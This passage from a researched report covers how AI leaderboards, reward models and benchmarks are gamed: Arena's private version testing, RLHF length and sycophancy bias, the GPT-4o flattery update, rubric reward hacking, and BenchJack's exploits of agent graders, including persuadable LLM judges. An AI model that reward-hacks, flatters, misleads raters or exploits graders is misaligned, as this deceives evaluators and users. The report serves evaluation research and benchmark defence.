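The practice may have started earlier. Google took first place on 14 November 2024, OpenAI took it on 20 November, and Google regained it a day later with another model. Singh and colleagues think Google was unlikely to regain it so quickly unless it was testing several versions at once, but the evidence is circumstantial.

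A developer that enters more versions also receives more of the visitors' questions. When Cohere went from one version to three, its share of the questions rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Arena also showed some models far more often than others. At the extreme, single models from Google and OpenAI each appeared in 34% of a day's sampled battles, while the highest figure for Reka, a small startup, was 3.3%. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena's data and Google 19.2%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. (Anyone can download an open-weight model.)

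The questions are useful because they recur. About 7% of those from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025. To estimate how much a developer could gain, the researchers trained a small model on three mixtures of data with different shares of Arena conversations. The version trained without Arena conversations won 23.5% of comparisons with a Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions taken from Arena. The version trained on 70% Arena conversations won 49.9%. Accuracy on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, was 66.5% for the first version and 65.9% for the second.

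Arena also stopped showing many models without announcing it. In March and April 2025, 205 of the 243 public models averaged ten or fewer battles, but Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. The share of questions in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025, so a model that was good at Russian but disappeared early would score too low. In a simulation with four invented models, retiring one halfway through changed the whole ranking.

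The Cohere researchers tested the effect of choosing between versions by entering two identical copies of one of their own models without telling Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The scores had standard errors of about 11 points, so identical copies would differ by about 12 points on average, and a 17-point gap is not unusual. Two versions of a larger model, each slightly better than the other on some benchmarks, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

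The researchers also simulated developers testing up to 50 versions of differing quality. Developers gained about 50 points by testing 20 versions, according to the main text, although a summary elsewhere in the paper gives a gain of about 100 points for testing 10.

### The operators' reply

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena (Chatbot Arena's new name) thanked the researchers but disputed most of their main claims. It objected most strongly to the 100-point figure, because the simulation drew the versions' scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation did not use the Bradley–Terry model. By LMArena's analysis, testing 50 versions gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the gain shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive.

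The two sides nearly agree about identical versions. For the same 50 versions and 3,000 votes, the paper's appendix gives 17.7 points, using an approximation that runs high, and the exact calculation gives about 14. They disagree about versions that differ. Singh and colleagues count the best version's whole advantage as bias, while LMArena says that any sizeable gain must come from a better model and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best one. LMArena is right that the part of the gain that comes from a better model is real. But that gain is fair to rivals only if they had the same chance to choose their best version, and it helps users only if the versions that win votes are also more useful.

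LMArena also pointed out that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlap, so the difference between their scores could be due to chance. But a developer can still benefit from chance if it is allowed to keep the higher score.

LMArena said that any provider may submit as many public and private versions as capacity allows, and that large companies submit more because they build more. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two or three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. This is good evidence against simple favouritism towards all the large companies. But a rule that applies to everyone doesn't much help developers who don't know about it or have only one model to enter.

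Singh and colleagues called the testing policy "unstated". LMArena replied that its rules on unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024, and that it had always published results only for publicly available models. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, an old version of the rules, does describe anonymous testing, with results sent privately to the developer. It also says that providers may test multiple versions, but the surviving copy includes amendments from summer 2025, and LMArena's reply lists that statement among its future plans. Developers could therefore have known about anonymous testing in 2024, but they probably could not have learned from the rules that they could enter many versions at once. The Cohere team, which had been submitting models since March 2024, says it learned this from talking to the organisers that November.

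LMArena also rejected the claim that open models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard, and gave the figure as 40.9%. The difference is mostly a matter of definition. The paper's estimate is 8.9% of the data for fully open-source models, and 38.6% when open-weight models are included. LMArena explained the uneven sampling by saying that it showed the best models more often, whoever had made them, to improve visitors' experience. This is a sensible reason, but the practice also sends more data to companies already ahead.

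The training experiment produced a relative gain of 112% in the small model's win rate on ArenaHard. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions judged by a language model instead of human voters. Singh and colleagues used it because its rankings correlate very closely with Arena's. The experiment shows that training on Arena's conversations helps with Arena's kind of question, but the size of the gain on Arena itself is uncertain. The correlation was observed among existing models, and Goodhart's point was that such correlations tend to break down once people optimise for the measure.

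LMArena conceded more on procedure than on the statistics. It promised to state explicitly that all providers could test several versions, and to mark retired models clearly. If more than ten models had been tested in parallel, it also promised to label a model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes after its release.

This last promise revealed a weakness in the old rule. LMArena announced a model's score once the model had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing, so the first public score could rest entirely on the votes the developer had used to choose the model. If the developer had tested 27 equally good versions, that score would be about 16 points too high on average. With ten, it would be about 12 points too high, and the new label would not apply.

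### Llama 4 Maverick

Collecting new votes removes the effect of luck on a model's score, but it doesn't correct for a model that is good at winning votes and less good at anything else. In April 2025, Meta's new model, Llama 4 Maverick, took second place on Arena behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, the version on Arena gave expressive answers full of emoji. Users who tried the version Meta had released noticed that it didn't answer this way.

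Meta had labelled the Arena version "experimental", but many users assumed it was the public version. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta's interpretation of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". LMArena released more than 2,000 of the battles, added the public version to the site and promised to update its rules.

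Most of the blame belongs to Meta, which knew that the two models were different. But LMArena's policy was to rank only publicly available models, and the word "experimental" in the model's name was a reason to ask whether it was publicly available. LMArena could have sent Meta one email asking for written confirmation that the two versions were identical. Arena now requires this confirmation when a model joins the leaderboard before its public release.

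### Correcting for style

The operators already knew that voters tend to prefer longer answers with more headings, bold text and lists, and in August 2024 they introduced a correction called style control. It adds terms to the Bradley–Terry formula for the differences in length and formatting between the two answers. Fitting the formula to all the votes estimates how much each feature affects voters' choices, and the models' scores exclude that effect.

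For example, a model that wins 60% of its votes against a rival leads by about 70 points. If its answers are usually longer, and the fit attributes 40 of those points to the extra length, its corrected lead is about 30.

Style control adjusts only for the features its designers chose to measure. Emoji, a chatty tone and flattery could still have helped Maverick. It can also overcorrect, since some answers are longer because they contain more of what the visitor asked for. Still, it makes padding an answer a much less reliable way to climb the leaderboard, and the operators could apply it to votes they already had.

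### Voters with a motive

Voters may also want a particular model to win. Singh and colleagues cite several studies that found attackers could, with few resources, work out which model had written an answer and raise a model's rank by targeted voting. Arena limits the number of votes from each internet address, screens for bots and looks for suspicious users. Singh and colleagues did not investigate whether anyone had manipulated the votes, which would be hard to do without Arena's raw data. They note that manipulation may be easier because Arena tells developers when a test begins and which codename their model has.

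### A company that ranks its customers

The university project is now a company. It shortened its name from LMArena to Arena, according to the investor Lightspeed. SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026) reports that it raised $100 million in seed funding in May 2025 and $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion, with Felicis and the University of California's asset managers leading the second round. In October it raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led that round. Arena also released an Alignment Index, which is meant to measure how AI departs from human values in real use.

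The company's income comes from a paid evaluation service it launched in September 2025. Felicis says the world's leading model developers use it, so Arena takes money from companies it ranks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that the service's annualised revenue reached $100 million in June 2026. The whole company's annualised revenue had been $30 million in January. None of this shows that payment has affected a ranking. But the developers who pay are probably also the ones who most value being able to test privately and withdraw, so Arena has a financial reason to keep the rule its critics most wanted to change.

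Arena's current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keep most of the private testing:

- A developer may test several unreleased versions under codenames. The only stated limit is the system's capacity.
- Arena shares the results with the developer privately after at least 1,000 votes, then removes the model. The developer may withdraw it earlier.
- If the developer later releases the model, its score is "preliminary" until it has enough new votes. The rules do not say how many are enough.
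- Once testing of a released model has begun, nobody can stop it, and Arena will publish the score.
- At least one of the two models in every battle must be public, and at least 20% of battles must be between two public models.

The preliminary label no longer depends on how many models were in testing, which closes the gap for developers with ten versions or fewer. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, as its critics had asked. It has not adopted their two most important proposals, which were to publish every version's score permanently and to set a strict limit on versions (they suggested three at a time). Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on 30 April 2026, had much the same rules on private testing.

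Transparency about votes is harder to judge. In 2025 LMArena promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from 1 July that year. Under the current rules, however, Arena releases "a fraction of the data collected from the platform", which anyone can use to audit the leaderboard.

### Does control over the rules create a stronger duty?

Arena's operators could foresee better than most designers that developers would test many versions and pick the best, because ImageNet's organisers had publicly explained the same effect after the Baidu case. Arena's operators also know how many versions each developer has entered, which outsiders can only estimate. They can fix the problem with modest effort, since a new leaderboard score needs only one or two thousand new votes and tens of millions of people visit the site.

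Arena's operators have also taken on the role of a neutral judge. When LMArena announced its first funding, it promised that the site would "always be a neutral, open, community-driven space". That promise, together with their control and income, gives them a stronger duty than GLUE's designers had, and a much stronger one than the university group behind Mend.

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a small academic team faced heavy demands from many developers, and that some of the problems may have built up gradually through concessions to large providers. Limited resources were a fair excuse in 2023, but they are a poor one now that Chatbot Arena is run by a company with $100 million in annualised revenue.

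Changing the rules every week also makes scores hard to compare from one month to the next, and an operator could use the changes to please its customers. A designer with this power therefore has to announce each change, explain it and apply it to everyone. Arena has made a reasonable start by keeping a public log of changes to its scoring methods since July 2025.

There is also a good argument for private testing. LMArena says that it lets ordinary users influence which models companies release, and a developer that had to publish every failed experiment might test in-house instead. Arena could allow private testing but reduce how much developers gain from it. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, 2026) proposes a ranking method that uses developers' own rankings of their models. In simulations of this method, developers gained little from entering near-copies, even when they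 ranked their models wrongly.

A simpler remedy would be to leave a new model off the main ranking until it has enough new votes, and to show beside its score how many versions the developer tested. Arena already has that number, and publishing it would not reveal the score of any model the developer abandoned.

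## What do rater guidelines and reward models teach a model to do?

A company that trains a model on human preferences usually hires raters and, unlike Arena, gives them written instructions on which answers to prefer. It then turns their choices into a score used directly in training. A habit among the raters, or a badly chosen instruction, can therefore affect a product that millions of people use.

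### From a written rule to a trained model

OpenAI described the process in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), its paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT:

1. Researchers write guidelines on what makes one answer better than another.
2. Raters read a request with four to nine answers and rank them. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs.
3. A reward model learns from these pairs to give the preferred answer the higher score.
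4. Reinforcement learning trains the policy, as the model in training is known, on the reward model's scores.

In step 3, training reduces this loss for each pair:

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Here r is the reward model's score for an answer, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns a difference in scores into a probability. This is the Bradley–Terry formula that Arena uses, on a different scale.

Suppose a user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and asks for comment. A reward model scores an answer that corrects the mistake at 1.0 and one that warmly agrees at 0.6. These scores imply a σ(−0.4), or 40%, chance that a rater will prefer the agreeable answer. If a hurried rater prefers it, the loss is −log 0.40, or about 0.91, compared with 0.51 if the rater had chosen the correction. Training then raises the score of the chosen answer and lowers the other, with a bigger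 change when the choice was less expected. If one step moves each score by 0.3, the agreeable answer now has 0.9 and the correction 0.7, so the reward model scores the false answer higher.

One careless choice among thousands hardly affects a reward model, but a preference shared by many raters can. Suppose raters choose the agreeable answer 55% of the time when two answers are otherwise equally good. The reward model minimises its average loss by scoring agreeable answers about 0.2 higher, since log(0.55/0.45) is about 0.2. The policy is then trained to raise its score, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from its starting point. If training continued until no further gain was possible, it would multiply the odds of an agreeable answer by e^(0.2/β). With β at 0.1, a policy that began by agreeing half the time would end up agreeing 88% of the time. InstructGPT used a β of 0.02, which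 would make the odds more than 20,000 to 1. Real training stops well before that point, and many other features affect the score, but a slight preference among raters can clearly become a strong one in the model.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces formally how comparisons shape the reward and how the reward shapes the policy in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes an analysis in which training makes a model more or less agreeable depending on whether the starting model's more agreeable answers tend to get the higher reward.

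### What the guidelines put first

InstructGPT's raters looked for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. Their guidelines for the final evaluation included the rule "For most tasks, being truthful and harmless is more important than being helpful." A rater could still favour an answer that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the task was in a high-stakes area such as medicine or law.

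While collecting the training data, however, OpenAI had told raters to put helpfulness first. The reward model therefore learned a different order of priorities from the one that OpenAI used to judge the finished model and that its researchers described as "what we really care about". They explained that putting harmlessness first in training would have required deciding when a model should refuse a request, which they left for later work. They deserve credit for disclosing the mismatch, since a reader who saw only the final guidelines would have drawn the wrong conclusion about what the model had learned.

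The researchers' instruction that raters reward epistemic humility, meaning honesty about uncertainty, may also have backfired. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed several possibilities. The researchers suspected that raters had come to favour hedged answers and that the reward model had learned this preference. They didn't test this by training a second model with different rater instructions.

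Firmer evidence comes from a related task, in which crowd workers write test questions instead of rating answers. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined the instructions for 14 language benchmarks in *Don't Blame the Annotator*. On average, 72.7% of the example questions in a benchmark's instructions shared one simple pattern of words, and the same pattern appeared in 60.5% of the questions that workers then wrote. For one benchmark, about 36% of the examples asked "What is the name", or something very close, and so did about 59% of the collected questions. The pattern was much less common in questions written without any examples for two benchmarks, so the workers had probably learned it from the instructions.

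Parmar and colleagues also trained models only on questions that followed the pattern. The smaller models scored an average of 55.9 on test questions that followed it and 42.2 on the rest. The gap was smaller for larger models. Rating differs from writing, but raters also learn what a company wants from a few worked examples. A company could therefore vary those examples and count how often its raters then favour each pattern.

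Outsiders can rarely do this counting. OpenAI has published the InstructGPT guidelines for final evaluation and its Model Spec, and Anthropic has published a constitution for its Claude models. The Model Spec and the constitution describe how a finished model should behave, and both discourage flattery. But to judge a reward model, an outsider would also need to know what the raters read, which examples they saw and how long they had for each answer.

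### Longer answers

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examines how much of the improvement from this kind of training is just length. The researchers trained small models, with 7 billion parameters, on three sets of preferences. One was WebGPT, in which people had compared long answers to general questions. Training on it raised the average answer length from 100 tokens (words or parts of words) to 230. When the researchers compared rewards within groups of answers of similar length, they found that only 2% of the rise in reward on WebGPT came from anything other than length. On the other two sets, the figures were 27% and 53%.

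Researchers trained a model using, in place of the reward model, a formula that measured only how close an answer was to a target length. Its answers beat the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for a model trained on the real reward model. Language models judged these comparisons in place of humans, and they may favour long answers. That bias can't be the whole explanation, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced even longer text but won only 48% of the time.

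WebGPT's raters preferred the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, almost the same preference as in the example above, but the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. A designer could have found the raters' preference before training by counting how often they chose the longer answer, although that count alone would have made the problem look small.

Fixing length bias is harder. Singhal and colleagues removed training examples until raters preferred the longer and shorter answers equally often. On a set of technical questions, this produced shorter answers that beat those from standard training 57% of the time. But on WebGPT, the rebalanced reward model predicted raters' choices barely better than chance, and on the third set its scores still followed length closely. Some questions need a long answer, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a study in which two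 methods of reducing length bias more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters had preferred the longer one. The paper also argues that correcting a single bias tends to redirect the training pressure to others.

According to *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), reward models depart from human preferences most on vague answers and answers full of jargon, by more than 50% on its measure. The departure was about 15% for headings and other structure, so the preference for structure comes mostly from people.

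### Answers that agree with the user

A sycophantic model seeks approval at the expense of accuracy, for example by agreeing with a user's false belief. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found this behaviour in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

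To test whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset and had GPT-4 label each pair for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. A statistical model using these labels predicted 71.3% of raters' choices on new pairs. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters mildly favoured agreement, but they also rewarded truthfulness.

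The researchers then tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive, sycophantic answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. This was a severe test, because the sycophantic answers were the most persuasive of thousands of attempts.

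Optimising for such a score doesn't always make a model more sycophantic. When Sharma and colleagues used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured fell. Two kinds rose during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model already showed some sycophancy before that training began. With very little effort, the researchers also got the reward model to select less sycophantic answers, by adding a user's request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation it scored.

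In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured 13 versions of open models at successive stages of training. Dropping a correct answer when the user objects was largely absent from the base models, trained only to predict text, but present in every version with further training. Some of these versions had learned from example answers but not yet from preferences, so raters' comparisons can't be the only cause.

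Writing a better guideline may not be enough either. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's Gemma model compared answers using Claude's constitution, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. The reward model fitted to those comparisons still gave sycophancy a positive weight, which a designer who checked only the written rules would have missed. This reward model scored named qualities separately, so the researchers could see the weight and change it. Penalising sycophancy substantially reduced the effect of users' stated opinions on the reward model's ratings.

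### Convincing without being correct

More worryingly, training may teach a model to hide its mistakes from raters. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on questions about long passages and on programming problems. The 35 raters who judged answers to the questions had three minutes for each answer, and the ten students who judged programs had ten minutes for each program. For one version of the question task, the researchers used a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes.

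After training, the share of answers that raters approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share that were correct barely rose. With a reward model built for the task, raters' acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1% on questions the model got wrong both before and after training. For programs, that share rose by 18.3 points. The trained models cited selective or invented evidence, and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple checks raters tended to run.

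These figures are now in serious doubt. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* reports major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll corrected and repeated only one of the experiments, and found no support for the original claim. The question is still open, but the original percentages are not reliable evidence of what preference training typically does. The case for holding designers responsible doesn't depend on these percentages, because the evidence on length and agreement comes from other experiments.

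### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation. In it, the company attributed the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback.

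OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025. It says that the company trains on several reward signals at once and that their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

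A moderate change in the weights can make training encourage flattery instead of discouraging it, even if neither signal changes. Suppose, hypothetically, that flattery lowers the main signal by 0.3 points and raises users' ratings by 0.5. With weights of 80% and 20%, flattery lowers the combined score by 0.14 points, so training discourages it. With weights of 60% and 40%, flattery raises the combined score by 0.02 points, so training encourages it.

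Before release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt "slightly off", but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk for some time, but its release checks did not test for it. Its other behavioural tests looked good, and a small trial suggested that users liked the new model. The company chose to trust those results over the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

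The trial was a poor check for flattery because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had just added to training. If users' ratings favoured flattery, the trial results would too. An independent check required someone to judge the answers without regard to whether users enjoyed them, and OpenAI's expert testers came closest to doing this.

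By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to:

- treat problems such as deception or a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the metrics look good;
- add tests for sycophancy to its release process;
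- in some cases, let volunteers try a model before general release;
- announce small updates too, with their known limitations.

These are sensible changes, and the company was unusually open about its mistake. But outsiders have only its own account of the cause, and it didn't publish the weights or the trial's results.

### Rubrics and model graders

Many developers now use a language model to grade responses against a rubric (a list of weighted criteria) for each prompt. In principle, a rubric is clearer than one overall judgement because anyone can read the criteria. But it also makes the designer's omissions easier to exploit.

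Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model on medical and scientific questions. To catch false credit from the grader, they had three leading models from different companies check the same criteria. In medicine, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, all three checkers rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria, and this rose to 65% by the end of training. With a stronger grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The graders' typical errors included accepting answers that met only half of a two-part requirement and crediting claims that the answer only implied.

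The rubrics themselves were also flawed, and a better grader didn't fix that. When the three checkers compared medical answers using the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by about 1 point but reduced factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.9.

About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded an answer for including something. Suppose a rubric has ten equal criteria, nine for facts to mention and one for making no false statements. An accurate answer with five of the facts scores 6 out of 10, while a rambling one with all nine facts and a dangerous error scores 9. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for this mechanism is correlational. They also ran each training set-up only once, and models made all the final judgements.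 Still, designers can add up a rubric's weights before training, and 90% on inclusion should be an obvious warning.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a flaw into the reward by giving a small model a bonus whenever its answer showed a particular quirk, such as praising itself or using certain words. A separate grader scored the same answers without the bonus. The model learned to exploit the quirk in six of eight settings, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478 of training. On a medical benchmark, ordinary training raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

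Models began exploiting a quirk sooner when it already tended to appear in good answers. With only six cases, this is just a plausible pattern, but it fits the evidence on length bias, which is hard to remove because long answers are often better.

One simple precaution is to hide a random selection of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so that the model can't rely on satisfying any particular one. In *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), hiding 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best and kept the reward close to its usual level. Hiding criteria makes them harder to exploit, but the designer still has to write any that are missing, such as a penalty for false statements.

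### When the designer is also the developer

The designer of a public benchmark can often say, with some justification, that a developer chose to game it. A company that trains its own model on its own reward model is solely responsible for the result, because it writes the guidelines, hires the raters, sets the weights and decides when to stop.

The GPT-4o update does badly on the tests of contribution, foreseeability, prevention and role. OpenAI added the signal and, by its own account, had discussed the risk. Sharma and colleagues had published their findings and their test for sycophancy in 2023, so checking for it would have taken very few resources compared with training a model. OpenAI also sold the product to people who, as it later recognised, were using it for deeply personal advice.

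A thumbs-up records how an answer felt before the user acted on it. This weakens the defence that users liked the answers and a company has no business overruling them, though the defence has some merit, since a model that constantly corrected people would be unpleasant and often wrong. OpenAI accepts that "it’s ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". Its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so the update failed by the company's own standard as well as its critics'.

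The problem of many hands can also arise inside one company. If one team improves memory and another adds user ratings, each can show that its own change passed testing. Thompson proposed making particular people responsible for monitoring the whole structure. OpenAI's promise to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch comes close to that, if whoever approves it can also refuse.

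When a company or university publishes its preference data and others train on it, the publisher is in much the same position as the designer of a benchmark. It can't supervise every developer, but it can report how often its raters chose the longer or more agreeable answer, and developers can repeat the count before they train.

### The position of raters

A reward model learns to copy raters' choices, but the raters control very little of the process. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, selecting them partly for how often they agreed with its own researchers. The raters couldn't see the context in which someone would use an answer, and most comparisons were judged by only one rater. They agreed with each other about 73% of the time. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that the model was learning their own preferences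 as well as the raters', because the researchers wrote the instructions and settled the difficult cases.

It would therefore be unfair to blame raters for what the model learns if they follow the guidelines. Even a rater who carelessly prefers a longer answer contributes only one of many thousands of choices, and only the company can see the pattern across them. If raters have three minutes and no way to check facts, the company should expect them to judge partly by confidence and polish.

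Nineteen of InstructGPT's raters, fewer than half, answered a voluntary survey. Most of the 19 were from Southeast Asia and the United States. All said the instructions were clear, and 17 agreed that the pay was fair. Because so few answered and the questions came from the company paying them, the survey is weak evidence about this project and no evidence about other employers. The raters could also question the researchers in a shared chat room, and the researchers amended instructions that proved confusing or inconsistent, which is a more useful precedent. Raters see thousands of answers side by side, so they may well be the first to notice that a guideline rewards the wrong thing, but this helps only if someone at the company is required to listen to them.

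## What do security audits of agent benchmarks find?

A chatbot can raise its score with a rater only by changing its answer. An agent can also run programs, edit files and often search the internet, so it may be able to reach the answers or the program that grades its work. *Background*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), explains that the ability to run code opens up many unintended ways to solve a task. Designers can't take the tools away, because an agent benchmark is meant to test how well a model uses them.

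Cybench is a set of hacking puzzles in which an agent has to break into a system or examine files to find a secret string, called a flag. CAISI discovered that its agents had found one flag in a configuration file where someone had left it by accident.

### What BenchJack found

To find such openings before models do, Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, built BenchJack, which sets a coding agent to attack a benchmark. The attack has three stages:

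1. The agent reads the benchmark's code and maps the points where a tested model's work reaches the grader.
2. It checks the code for eight classes of flaw, which the researchers drew from past incidents, and records which tasks each flaw affects.
3. It writes an exploit, runs it and keeps improving it, aiming for the highest score it can get without doing the tasks.

| Class of flaw | What goes wrong |
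|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent and the grader share an environment, so the agent can change things the grader relies on |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference answers |
| Running the agent's input | The grader treats text from the agent as code and runs it |
| Persuadable judge | A language model grades the answer and may obey instructions written inside it |
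| Weak text matching | The grader accepts any answer that happens to contain the right words |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | The scoring program skips a check, or fails to count an error as a failure |
| Trusting the agent's output | The grader accepts results that the agent could have written itself |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task doesn't need |

The researchers also turned these classes into a list of 30 questions for designers, the Agent-Eval Checklist.

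BenchJack reported 219 flaws across ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified (which OpenAI had already stopped using), WebArena (which tests web browsing) and OSWorld (which tests desktop computer use). Its exploits got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving a single task. On the tenth, AgentBench, the score stayed below 90% because it combines very different kinds of task.

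The number of flaws in a benchmark is a poor guide to how easily a model could exploit it. Most flaws affected either one task or all of them. Poor isolation was less common than some other classes of flaw, but a single case could make a whole benchmark exploitable, while many errors in individual tasks barely changed the score.

Wang and colleagues then had a second agent repair the benchmarks. The repairs blocked almost all the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones when it attacked the repaired versions. The share of hackable tasks (those an agent can pass without doing the work) fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, the loopholes were still open. An outsider who reports one exploit to the maintainers may therefore achieve little if the design allows many others.

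Repair worked well on four benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. They tended to keep the agent away from the grader and to read the agent's output in a strict format. After three rounds of attack and repair, BenchJack could hack fewer than 10% of their tasks, and none on WebArena or OSWorld.

### Possible exploits and real ones

Wang and colleagues ruled out developer-assisted cheating. Each exploit had to run the benchmark in the official way, leave its code unchanged beforehand, use a default or minimal agent, and rely only on what a model could see and do in a normal run. A model could find the same exploits by itself, either in training or during a test. Exploits that needed a developer's help would have been a trivial finding, since anyone who controls a computer can make it display a perfect score, and a company can give its model the answers. Zhong, Segal and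 colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, accept that no repair to a grader can stop a developer who controls the software that runs the test.

At least one attack seems to stretch this rule. On WebArena, a stand-in program played both the tested agent and the model that judged it, which would happen in practice only if an operator let a model grade itself. Critics could fairly discount that attack. Security engineers have known for decades not to trust input from strangers, which makes the benchmarks' flaws easier to foresee and therefore harder to excuse.

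A more important limit is that an exploitable test may not have been exploited. BenchJack's agent was told to cheat, so its near-perfect scores don't show how many points on any leaderboard came from cheating. Zhong and colleagues collected eight published exploits for Terminal-Bench and report that people had discovered all eight and that agents had not used them in the wild. Other exploits have affected published scores. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a model whose makers claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench. It had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the version history.

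### Automated repair

Zhong and colleagues measured how often agents can find exploits without seeing the grader's code. They gave three leading models 1,968 tasks from five command-line benchmarks and told them to pass without doing the work. A language model then checked each pass to rule out honest solutions. The researchers found exploits for 323 tasks, or 16%. They found exploits for 13 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, whereas BenchJack had hacked nearly all 89.

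Most of this difference probably comes from what the attacker knew. BenchJack read the grader and needed only one flaw that all the tasks shared, while these agents had to guess how the grader worked. The lower figure is a better estimate of what models of early 2026 would find in a normal run if they tried to cheat. Later models will probably guess better, so the higher figure is a better guide for a designer who expects a test to last.

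Zhong and colleagues also built a system that repairs graders automatically. It uses three agents in turn:

1. A hacker makes up to three attempts to pass the task without doing it.
2. A fixer changes the grader to block the exploit.
3. A solver attempts the task honestly. If it fails, the system discards the change and the fixer tries again.

The loop ends when all three of the hacker's attempts fail, or after ten rounds. Letting the hacker read the grader's code made the repairs stronger, as did letting fixers share repairs between tasks with similar graders. Gemini 3 Flash, a fairly weak model, did the hacking and fixing. The researchers then tested the repaired graders with a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could not see the graders' code. The KernelBench tasks in the table involve writing fast programs for graphics chips.

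| | KernelBench, before | KernelBench, after | Terminal-Bench, before | Terminal-Bench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published exploits that worked | 62% | 0% | 50% | 39% |
| The model's own attacks that worked | 76% | 0% | 39% | 17% |
| Honest attempts that passed | 98% | 98% | 76% | 65% |

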